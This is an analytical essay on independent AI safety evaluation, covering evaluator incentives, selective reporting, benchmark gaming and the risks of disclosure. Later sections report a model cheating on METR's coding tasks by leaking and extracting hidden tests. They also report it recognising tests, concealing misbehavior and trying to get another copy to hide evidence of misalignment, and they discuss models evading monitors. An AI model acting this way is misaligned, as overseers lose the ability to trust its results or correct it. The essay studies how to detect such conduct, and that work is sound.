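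Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing. METR doesn't take payment either, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also shares a building with some developers' staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports these disclosures. It adds that another of Anthropic's evaluators, Faculty, is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses.

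Developers' bargaining power also affects how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, before release. SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions, which include control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed them. An evaluator that insists on these conditions still risks losing the work to one that doesn't, unless all evaluators insist on them.

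### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluter

Evidence from industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor matters a great deal. The state required certain plants to choose and pay private auditors, who measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system there. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

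Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose them. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians did back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed a plant complying. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%, which would leave roughly 6%.

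In response, the plants cut pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once the auditors told the truth.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This is encouraging for AI, where evaluators are scarce, because it suggests that better terms can improve the work of existing evaluators. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed.

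### How many reports to recheck

A simple calculation shows how often someone would need to recheck an evaluator's work to make dishonesty unprofitable. Suppose that passing a model that should have failed gains the evaluator 50 units, in goodwill and future access, and that exposure costs it 200. If someone rechecks a share p of reports and a recheck always exposes a false pass, the expected cost of cheating is 200p. Cheating doesn't pay if

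200p ≥ 50, so p ≥ 25%.

At least one report in four therefore needs a recheck, and the evaluator must not know in advance which one. More generally, if G is the gain, L is the loss from exposure and d is the chance that a recheck detects a false pass, the condition is

p ≥ G / (d × L).

If rechecks detect only half of false passes, the share of reports that must be rechecked doubles to 50%. If they detect fewer than a quarter, even rechecking every report isn't enough.

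Another way to meet the condition is to reduce what the evaluator gains from a false pass. If the developer couldn't reward the evaluator with more work, and the gain fell from 50 to 10, rechecking 5% of reports would be enough. The changes in Gujarat reinforce one another in this way, because random assignment and central payment reduce the incentive that the back-checks have to offset.

### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

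Random assignment is hard when few auditors are qualified. NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organizations worldwide, and they are less interchangeable than auditors who measure smoke. A biosecurity group can't take over from a lab that studies models' internal workings. A random draw might have only two or three candidates, but even with two, neither could secure the next assignment by pleasing the developer. If only one group is qualified, someone other than the developer could at least choose which of its staff to send.

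Central payment is easier to arrange, but it would change less than it did in Gujarat, because METR and Transluce already take no money from the developers they are assessing. They still depend on those developers for access, which they could lose. A central fund would remove that dependence only if evaluators also had a right to access that didn't lapse after a critical report. A legal duty to undergo audits isn't enough by itself. Illinois' SB 315, for instance, has each developer hire its own auditor, much as Gujarat's plants did.

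Rechecks would work best on measurements. If the developer keeps a copy of the model and the test records, a second team can repeat a sample of the tests and see whether a monitoring system catches as much as reported. A judgement that a model is well aligned is harder to recheck, because two honest teams may disagree and no measurement can show which is right. The second team would also need the same access as the original evaluators, so more people would know the developer's secrets.

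The penalty for getting caught may also be weaker. A regulator might hesitate to ban one of three qualified evaluators, because doing so would remove a third of the capacity. But a nonprofit that depends on donations and its reputation could lose nearly everything if a recheck showed it had passed a dangerous model on purpose.

No evidence has emerged that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. They are more likely to accept a narrow scope, avoid an awkward question or soften a sentence, and a recheck of the published findings would miss all of these. A second team would have a better chance of catching them if it also had the evaluator's original plan, its early drafts, and a list of what the evaluator requested but didn't get.

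## How developers and models can respond strategically to disclosure

Evaluators can catch false results by rechecking them, but a developer can also mislead them with true ones. It can choose a test that dangerous models often pass, publish only its best run, or train its model on the questions. The model can also distort a result by cheating, or by behaving better when it recognizes a test. A developer that discloses nothing at least gives a wary reader reason to be suspicious, whereas these strategies produce results that look informative.

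### An honest test can still mislead

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how much a person can gain by choosing what evidence to gather for someone else, if they must report it honestly. Their example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation and has to tell the judge everything it finds. The same calculation applies to a developer that designs a safety test for a regulator.

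Suppose 30% of models are safe enough to release, and the regulator approves a model if it is at least 50% sure the model is safe enough. Neither the developer nor the regulator yet knows whether this model is. With no test, the regulator is only 30% sure, so it rejects the model. With a perfect test, it approves every safe model and no others, so the developer wins approval 30% of the time.

The developer can do better with a worse test. Let the test pass every safe model and also a fraction x of the unsafe ones. The share of passing models that are safe is then

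0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The developer wants the fraction of unsafe models that pass, x, to be as large as possible while at least half of all passing models are safe, which gives x = 3/7. Out of 100 models, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A regulator that sees a pass correctly works out that the model has a 50% chance of being safe, and approves it. The developer therefore wins approval 60% of the time.

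No other test would get the developer more approvals. A test can't change how many models are safe, so the regulator's confidence that a model is safe, averaged over all the results it might see, has to stay at 30%. If the regulator approves a share a of models and is at least 50% sure that each one is safe, then 0.5a can't exceed 0.3, so a can't exceed 0.6.

The regulator in this example knows exactly how the test works and reasons correctly, but the test does not make its decisions more accurate. If it rejected all 100 models without testing, it would be right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the test, it is right about the 30 safe models it approves and the 40 unsafe ones it rejects, which is also 70.

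An evaluator can recognize such a test because a fail is much stronger evidence than a pass. Only unsafe models fail, so a fail is conclusive, but a pass is barely enough evidence to accept a model as safe. The evaluator should therefore ask how often a dangerous model would pass. A low token limit, for instance, could allow many dangerous models to pass. A developer can estimate the rate by running the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and the evaluator should be wary of a developer that has no estimate.

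The obvious remedy is for the evaluator to design the test. If the developer has to design it, the regulator can require more confidence that a model is safe before approving it. With a threshold of 80%, the developer can win approval at most 37.5% of the time (0.3/0.8), and unsafe approvals fall from 30 to 7.5 per 100 models evaluated. The regulator would have to refuse approval even when a result left it 60% sure the model was safe and it was tempted to approve.

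Part of the problem is that approval is all or nothing. If the regulator instead let a developer sell to a share of customers equal to the regulator's confidence that the model was safe, the expected share would be 30% whatever the test. A developer that cared only about its number of customers would then gain nothing by weakening the test. Staged releases work a little like this, but they are less attractive for the worst dangers, because a model that could help with a biological attack is dangerous even with few customers.

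Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer can't hide a result once it has one. Many developers can, which makes their position stronger still.

### Reporting the best run

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes the highest score. If the scores differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution, the published score has an even chance of overstating the true score by at least 1.5 standard deviations. This is because each score has a probability of about 0.933 of falling below that level, so the probability that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. The average overstatement is slightly larger, at 1.54 standard deviations.

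Suppose a developer runs a test ten times and publishes only the best score. If the true score is 60 and the standard deviation is 3 points, the published score will average 64.6. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The best of two scores overstates the true score by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the best of 100 by only about 2.5. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would publish its lowest score, which would tend to understate the model's abilities.

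Selection does more damage when the result is a pass or a fail. The earlier test flagged 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If 10% of models are dangerous, one clean run lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%. But if the developer runs the test ten times and publishes any clean run it gets, a dangerous model has an 89% chance of producing one, assuming the misses are independent. The chance that the model is dangerous after the published result is then 9%, but a reader who doesn't know about the other nine runs will still think it is 2.4%.

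Something like this happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models, found that the organizers let a few companies test many versions in private and release only the best one. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had as many as 27 private versions on the site. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have overstated their quality by about two standard deviations.

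In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that choosing the highest-scoring of ten versions added about 100 points to a company's score. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes against the lower-rated model. But real versions also differ in quality, so a company that picks the highest scorer may be getting a better model as well as benefiting from chance.

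The researchers weren't neutral, since several worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals, and they asked the organizers about this in November 2024. The next month the organizers published a policy in which they promised that all models would appear at a consistent rate, but the researchers say they still saw differences. The researchers also accept that private testing has a legitimate use, because it lets companies test unfinished models anonymously. They would allow each company to test perhaps three versions at a time and have the organizers permanently publish every score.

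An evaluator should be suspicious of a single impressive score reported without the number of attempts, or of a released model that can't match the announced result. The full remedy is to publish every run. An easier, partial remedy is to run the chosen version again. The new score has no selection bias because nobody picked it from a set of results, and the drop from the old score roughly shows how much of that score was luck.

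### Training to a published test

Frequent testing also gives a company the test's questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 models with public weights received less than a third combined. They also trained models on different mixtures of data. As the share of Chatbot Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

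The researchers take this as a sign that companies can tune models to the leaderboard without improving them in general. The win rate alone isn't enough to confirm this, because people who vote on the website also use chatbots for other things, and the answers they prefer may be better. A test drawn from a different source would help determine whether the models had improved in general.

Evaluators can apply the same idea to any published test by writing new questions of equal difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 published questions right but only 70 of 100 new ones. The 20-point gap is more than three times what chance would typically produce. If the model has memorized a share m of the published questions and answers the rest as well as it answers new ones, then

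0.9 = m + 0.7(1 − m),

so m is two-thirds. That is only a rough estimate, since training on a question may improve the answer without fixing it in memory, and the new questions may be harder than their author thinks.

If a safety test's harmful requests are published, a developer can train its model to refuse them while leaving it willing to answer similar ones. The model then scores better but is almost as dangerous as before. Evaluators can quickly check for this by rewording or translating the requests and seeing whether the model still refuses.

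Other researchers need to know how a test was done to repeat it or find its mistakes, but a developer can use the same details to get a better score. A reasonable compromise is to publish the subject, format, scoring rules and a few sample questions, and to keep the rest secret. A second evaluator can then repeat the test if given the full version confidentially.

Secret questions don't stay secret for long when tests run on the developer's servers, so evaluators need fresh sets and shouldn't give every developer the same one. Secrecy also protects only the questions, so if everyone knows that a biology test is multiple choice, a developer can raise its model's score on multiple-choice biology without changing how helpful the model is in a laboratory.

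### When the model cheats

A model may exploit a weakness in a test even if its developer never meant it to. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

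Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

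| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops those attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the scoring rule alone determines whether the model's result on this task is above, below or at that threshold. If the set has few long tasks, a handful of such changes can greatly alter the estimate.

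None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves without cheating, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task legitimately. Counting it as success gives credit for finding a bug in METR's software, and a real employer's task would have different bugs or none. Dropping the attempts that involved cheating would be fair if cheating were equally common everywhere, but here it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

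METR didn't regard any of the figures as a robust measure of what Sol could do. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond others on software and research tasks, and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based that judgement on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Because its independent measurement had failed, METR had to rely more on OpenAI.

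If one scoring choice moves a model's time horizon from 11 hours to 270, the estimate may be unreliable, but readers can see this only if the evaluator publishes the results under each scoring method, as METR did. Evaluators should also report how many attempts involved cheating, close the loopholes, and rerun those tasks with the same instructions. METR thinks the wording of a task and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer that advises on the wording could change the score without changing the model.

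### When the model recognizes a test

Anyone who reads the transcript can see cheating, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can leave a transcript that looks perfect. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. METR, which could read Sol's raw written reasoning, saw the model reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation.

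A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to an evaluator only if it changes what the model does. Suppose 10% of models would misbehave in real use, and a test catches 80% of those and never flags a good one. After a clean result, the chance that the model is bad falls to about 2%. If bad models recognize the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 40% of them, and the chance after a clean result is about 6%. If they recognize it nine times in ten, the chance is about 9%, only slightly below the 10% before testing.

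Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested only partly shows whether testing changes its behavior, because a model might mention the test without behaving differently, or recognize the test without mentioning it. A more useful experiment gives the model the same temptation in an obviously artificial setting and in one copied from real work, and compares how often it misbehaves in each. If it behaves much better in the artificial setting, evaluators should discount good scores from tests that look artificial.

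Sol openly cheated and concealed misbehavior, and OpenAI shared internal incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, since the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer problems, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

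By this reasoning, bad behavior and good behavior can both be cause for concern. To judge whether an improvement is reassuring, evaluators can look at how it came about. If a developer trains a model whenever its monitors catch it misbehaving, fewer catches could mean that the model misbehaves less or that it hides misbehavior better. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, which leaves the model with less pressure to conceal its intentions there. A developer that did train against it would have weaker evidence of good behavior, even if its monitors caught less misbehavior.

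An evaluator needs to know which monitoring results are used in training, and to keep at least one check out of training. Records of how staff use the model inside the company are also valuable because they come from real work. METR says that pre-release tests can't show whether a model is merely getting better at evading the monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

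### When a warning makes advice worse

METR's report on Sol opens with a notice that OpenAI's legal and communications team had to approve the report. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. But METR says that the review was informally understood to cover only confidentiality, and that it did not change the report's conclusions or tone. Notices like this are supposed to let readers adjust for possible bias. Experiments suggest that readers are bad at this, and that giving the notice sometimes increases the bias.

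Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students guess the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw each jar briefly from about three feet away and earned more for more accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was too high. Some suggestions from the second group came with a prominent note that the adviser gained from high guesses. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

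| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The guessers trusted the advisers less, but discounted their advice by only about $2.50 more than without disclosure. The guessers' errors grew and they earned less, although the drop in earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

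The researchers offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In a later experiment, people judged biased advice less unethical when the adviser had first disclosed the conflict of interest.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin-jar study in his dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. People tended to underestimate how much money the jars held, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the truth. The researchers therefore ran a second study, in which 261 people worked with the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 on average when they did not disclose this incentive and $255,394 when they did. A replication of the house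 study also found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little or no effect on the people who received the advice.

Other experiments had different results. In one on financial advice, disclosure did not increase exaggeration and left the client no worse off. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review others in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had a reputation to protect, faced penalties or worked under strong professional norms. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. In some, the adviser knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also gave advisers a reputation to protect, but still concluded that compulsory disclosure could make matters worse.

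In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) uses professional norms to reconcile some of these results. In her experiments, disclosure improved advice where the norm was to put clients first and worsened it where the norm was to make money. Advisers are also more likely to avoid a conflict of interest if they know in advance that they will have to disclose it.

An experiment in which students guess at coins is very different from a company writing a risk report. But Cain and Banker think the condition that matters most is that nobody can prove the advice was dishonest, and this condition is common in AI safety. Whether a model's odd behavior in a test was scheming or confusion is often a matter of judgement, and someone who wants it to be confusion can sincerely conclude that it was. When a developer discloses its commercial interest, an evaluator can't tell from that how much to adjust for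 this bias.

Disclosure can make bad advice harder to refuse. In one experiment that Sah describes, advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries, which they stood to gain from. When they disclosed this interest, 81% of people followed the advice, compared with 52% when they hid it. People trusted the advice less after disclosure, but followed it partly because they didn't want to deprive the adviser of the reward. In follow-ups, far fewer people complied if a third party disclosed the interest or if they could change their minds after the adviser had left. Embedded evaluators who have become friendly with a developer's staff would do better to reach their conclusions away from them.

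An evaluator should worry when a developer declares an interest but doesn't change who interprets the evidence. It is better to have someone without the interest interpret it separately. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which people gave less weight to biased advice when they could compare it with unbiased advice, but only under nearly perfect conditions. They had to receive both at once, know which was which, and be able to see that the biased advice was clearly slanted. A regulator could meet the first two conditions by refusing to read a developer's conclusion until it also had an outside one.

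### Fixing the plan in advance

A developer has much less room to act strategically if it and the evaluator have to commit to a plan before they see any results. The plan would specify the model version, the questions, the number of runs, the token limit, how to score cheating and what result would change the decision. If a developer registered ten runs and published one, everyone could see that nine were missing.

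Developers test their models constantly while building them, so registering every trial would be unworkable. It would be enough to require developers to register the tests they cite as evidence of safety, and to have an evaluator repeat the most important ones on the finished model. Developers could still experiment freely, but they couldn't present a lucky trial as the final test.

Publicly registering an evaluator's test plan would help a developer train its model for the test. The evaluator can avoid this by publishing only a fingerprint of the plan, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a word, and releasing the plan afterwards. A fingerprint doesn't stop an evaluator from registering ten plans and later revealing only the convenient one, so the registry would have to count the plans and require the evaluator to release all of them.

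Registration doesn't fix a badly designed test, so the evaluator still has to ask how often a dangerous model would pass. The plan also has to allow for unexpected results. If METR had applied its usual rule strictly to GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have reported a single figure of 11.3 hours, and readers would not have known how much that figure depended on how METR treated cheating. Evaluators should publish the planned result, then any others they think are informative, labeled as additions.

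## Who is helped and who is harmed when more is disclosed

Disclosure is meant to help outsiders tell safe developers from unsafe ones, but it can also lead to unequal treatment of people or companies. An insurer that learns who carries a gene for cancer can charge those people more, and a developer that learns which evaluators are strict can invite more lenient ones instead.

People who can see a difference usually act on it in their own interest, so an evaluator with an important finding has to consider who will use it, and for what, before deciding who should see it.

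### The Hirshleifer effect

Accurate information can do harm even when it is free, because it can prevent people from insuring against risk. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971).

Suppose ten developers know that one of them will lose 100 this year, say in a lawsuit over a faulty model, but not which one. Each can pay 10 into a pool that covers the loss. If a published evaluation reveals whose model is faulty before they set up the pool, the other nine have no reason to join. The tenth can't insure itself, because any insurer would charge it the full 100. The total loss is still 100, but one developer bears all of it.

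To put a number on the harm, suppose each developer starts with 110 and values an amount of money w at √w, which makes it dislike risk. With the pool, every developer ends up with 100, which it values at 10. With disclosure, nine keep 110 and one keeps 10. A developer that doesn't yet know which it will be expects

0.9 × √110 + 0.1 × √10 ≈ 9.76,

the same value it would get from a certain 95.2. Each developer would therefore give up about 4.8 to stop the evaluation from coming out first.

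However, an early warning can prevent the loss. If the tenth developer can repair its model for 30, it keeps 80, and the expected value rises to about 10.33, equivalent to a certain 106.8. In this example, disclosure is better than the insurance pool if the repair costs less than about 79.

*The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, presents a model in which public information helps people protect themselves but also limits the risks they can trade with one another. When insurance is the better protection, public information is harmful even if it is free and precise.

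The developers could have both if they set up the pool before the evaluation and agreed to share the cost of any repair. Each would then pay 3 and keep 107. So the Hirshleifer effect is a better argument for buying insurance early than for suppressing results. It is especially weak as an argument for hiding a dangerous fault, because insurance only redistributes money. It can't undo deaths, and many of the people at risk were never in the pool.

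### What happened when states published surgeons' death rates

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons that November. These "report cards" adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors know things about their patients that aren't in any database. A surgeon could therefore improve a score by turning away patients who were sicker than their data showed.

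Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for signs of this in the records of Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. They had data on about 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states over the same years. This removes nationwide trends but assumes that the two states would otherwise have changed in the same way as the others.

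The researchers measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before treatment. They also tracked heart attack patients as a check, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but a heart attack is an emergency and the patient usually goes to a nearby hospital.

| Average hospital spending in the year before treatment | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
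| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

The mix of bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards, while the mix of heart attack patients changed much as it did elsewhere. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that report cards lowered the average illness of bypass patients by about 4% to 5% by this measure.

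This harmed the sicker patients. Among heart attack patients, the share who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, but the whole increase was among people who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Those who had been in hospital got fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open an artery, and their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points. The healthier patients gained only slightly. Hospital spending also rose, though the increase wasn't statistically significant in a comparison limited to the two states and their neighbors.

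The report cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals took on sicker heart attack patients, which suggests that more of the difficult cases were reaching hospitals equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the report cards left patients and society worse off in the short run.

Anyone who looked only at bypass patients would have reached the opposite conclusion, because their death rate fell by about one percentage point. To see how this can happen, suppose a surgeon sees 80 low-risk patients, of whom 1% die after surgery, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die with surgery and 20% without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 2.8 patients die on average, and the published rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the high-risk patients, the published rate drops to 1%, but average deaths among all 100 patients rise to 4.8.

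### Why researchers still disagree about report cards

Other studies are more favorable to report cards. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall in New York's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The rate covers only patients who had the operation, so the fall may partly reflect changes in which patients were selected for surgery. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) notes that reviews of the evidence mostly find benefits, but the studies differ too much for firm conclusions.

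Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality of Care?*, challenge the selection finding. From 1990 to 1992, Pennsylvania's surgeons knew that report cards were coming, but patients couldn't yet see them. If surgeons had improved or had begun turning away sick patients, bypass deaths should have fallen. The report cards lowered the death rate by only 0.05 percentage points, so Chen and Meinecke conclude that neither happened. Dranove and colleagues, though, treated Pennsylvania's report cards as starting in 1993, after publication. Surgeons may have started avoiding sick patients only after the report cards were published, in which case both studies could be right.

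Survey evidence supports the idea that publishing surgeons' results changes whom they treat. In a survey that Leivaditis and colleagues describe, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient who needed emergency repair of a torn aorta. New York published results for bypass surgery but not for the aortic repair. What surgeons say in a survey may differ from what they do.

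Report cards may also affect racial groups differently. *Racial profiling* (2005), a study of New York's bypass surgery report card, raised the concern that doctors who believe minority patients are more likely to do badly would avoid them to protect their ratings. But the Commonwealth Fund's *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* describes research in which the same state's report cards helped minority patients reach better surgeons. Both effects can occur at once, since patients can use published scores to choose a surgeon, while surgeons have a reason to avoid patients they think will lower their scores.

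### Report cards for developers and evaluators

Suppose a regulator publishes what share of dangerous biology questions each developer's model refuses. Of every 10,000 biology questions, 10 are dangerous, and one developer's filter blocks 9 of those along with 100 harmless ones. The developer makes the filter stricter, and it then blocks all 10 dangerous questions and 2,000 harmless ones. The model's score rises from 90% to 100%, and another 1,900 harmless questions from students and researchers go unanswered. The extra safety may be worth that, but the score doesn't count blocked harmless questions, so it gives the developer no reason to consider them. It would help to also publish the share of harmless questions each model refuses.

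A developer can also keep its riskiest model out of the scores by not releasing it, while still using it internally. A table of released models would then leave out cases, as a table of surgery patients leaves out people who were ill but had no operation. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals report on everyone with an illness, not just those who had a particular operation. The equivalent for AI would be to score every model above a certain level of capability, whether or not the developer releases it.

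Evaluators would also be tempted to protect their records by declining hard cases, such as a new kind of model or one they had only a few days to test, if the public judged them by how many of the models they cleared later caused harm. Developers would then have the most trouble finding evaluators for the models that most need evaluation. Publishing which requests each evaluator declined, and why, would reveal some of this avoidance.

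Another option is to leave the hardest cases out of the record. Some states stopped counting patients whose heart attack had sent them into shock. According to Leivaditis and colleagues, doctors there became less reluctant to treat high-risk patients, but some groups may still go undertreated. A similar exemption for AI evaluators would remove the penalty for careless work on the models that need the most care. Keeping those cases in the record and judging evaluators by the quality of their methods would be safer, since even a careful evaluator will sometimes miss a danger.

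### Unequal effects on evaluators, small firms and customers

Publishing evaluators' records helps readers decide whom to trust, but developers can read them too. If one evaluator finds serious problems in 30% of the models it tests and another finds them in 10%, a developer that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to pick the second. The stricter evaluator then loses access to new models, and after a year or two it may know less about them than the more lenient one. Assigning evaluators to developers at random, as in Gujarat, would prevent this.

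Reporting also costs small developers proportionally more. A $2 million safety report takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 million a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion. A small company's silence is therefore much weaker evidence than a large company's that it has something to hide. In the earlier model of costly disclosure, a developer that loses 20 points of credit by publishing stays silent with any score below 40, while one that loses 1 point stays silent only below 2.

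Illinois' audit law avoids burdening small developers by covering only large frontier developers. But a small company might also build a dangerous model, which the law would not cover. A pooled fund could instead pay to evaluate any small developer's model that crosses a capability threshold.

Information about customers can also lead sellers to treat them unequally. Suppose a hospital would pay up to 100 for an AI system and a charity up to 60, and an extra copy costs the seller nothing. If the seller must set one price, it charges 60 and earns 120, and the hospital pays 40 less than it was willing to. If the seller learns what each would pay, it charges the hospital 100 and the hospital loses that gain. But if the charity would pay only 40, a seller that must set one price does best to charge 100 and sell only to the hospital. A seller that knows what each would pay would also offer the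 charity a price of 40, so the charity could get a system it would otherwise go without.

Developers publish little about how people use their models, and researchers would like to know more. They could learn a good deal from industry-wide figures, which would not reveal to a seller how much any one customer depends on its product.

### Finding biased systems

Disclosure can also uncover unfair treatment that is already happening. *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes a CV-screening tool that Amazon developed, which systematically disadvantaged women. An applicant rejected by such a tool sees only her own result, so she can't tell whether the tool treats women differently.

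An overall error rate may also hide the problem. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs, 800 from one group and 200 from another. A screening tool wrongly rejects 5% of the first group (40 people) and 30% of the second (60 people). Its overall rate of wrongful rejection is 10%, which might sound acceptable. Readers need separate rates for each group to see that the tool is six times as likely to reject a qualified person from the second.

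Cofone and Strandburg, law professors at Oxford and New York University, call this pattern of mistakes an error profile. It includes how often a system wrongly rejects people and wrongly accepts them. They would treat large differences between groups as grounds to demand more disclosure, unless the company can justify the differences. In their view, a company that uses an important system and can't produce an error profile has already failed a minimum standard.

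Publishing a tool's error profile has little downside. It doesn't show applicants how to fool the tool or rivals how to build it, and any unequal treatment it reveals was already happening.

Error profiles are less useful for the worst dangers of frontier AI. A hiring tool makes thousands of decisions, so its mistakes soon form a pattern, but a model that could help with a biological attack may have no record of harm until the first disaster. Evaluators have to rely on tests for those dangers, and the details of the tests can be dangerous too.

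### When publication is dangerous

A report that a model can help someone make a biological weapon warns the people who would prevent an attack, but it may also attract people who would attempt one. The balance depends largely on how much detail is disclosed. Readers can judge the risk if an evaluator reports that the model got novices past a serious laboratory obstacle in 12 of 20 trials, whereas publishing the transcripts would give attackers the advice that worked.

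Even the bare result helps an attacker somewhat, because it shows which model to try. This matters less if the developer repairs the safeguard before the evaluator publishes. But a long delay in publishing leaves other developers unaware of a weakness their own models may share, so the evaluator could warn them privately in the meantime.

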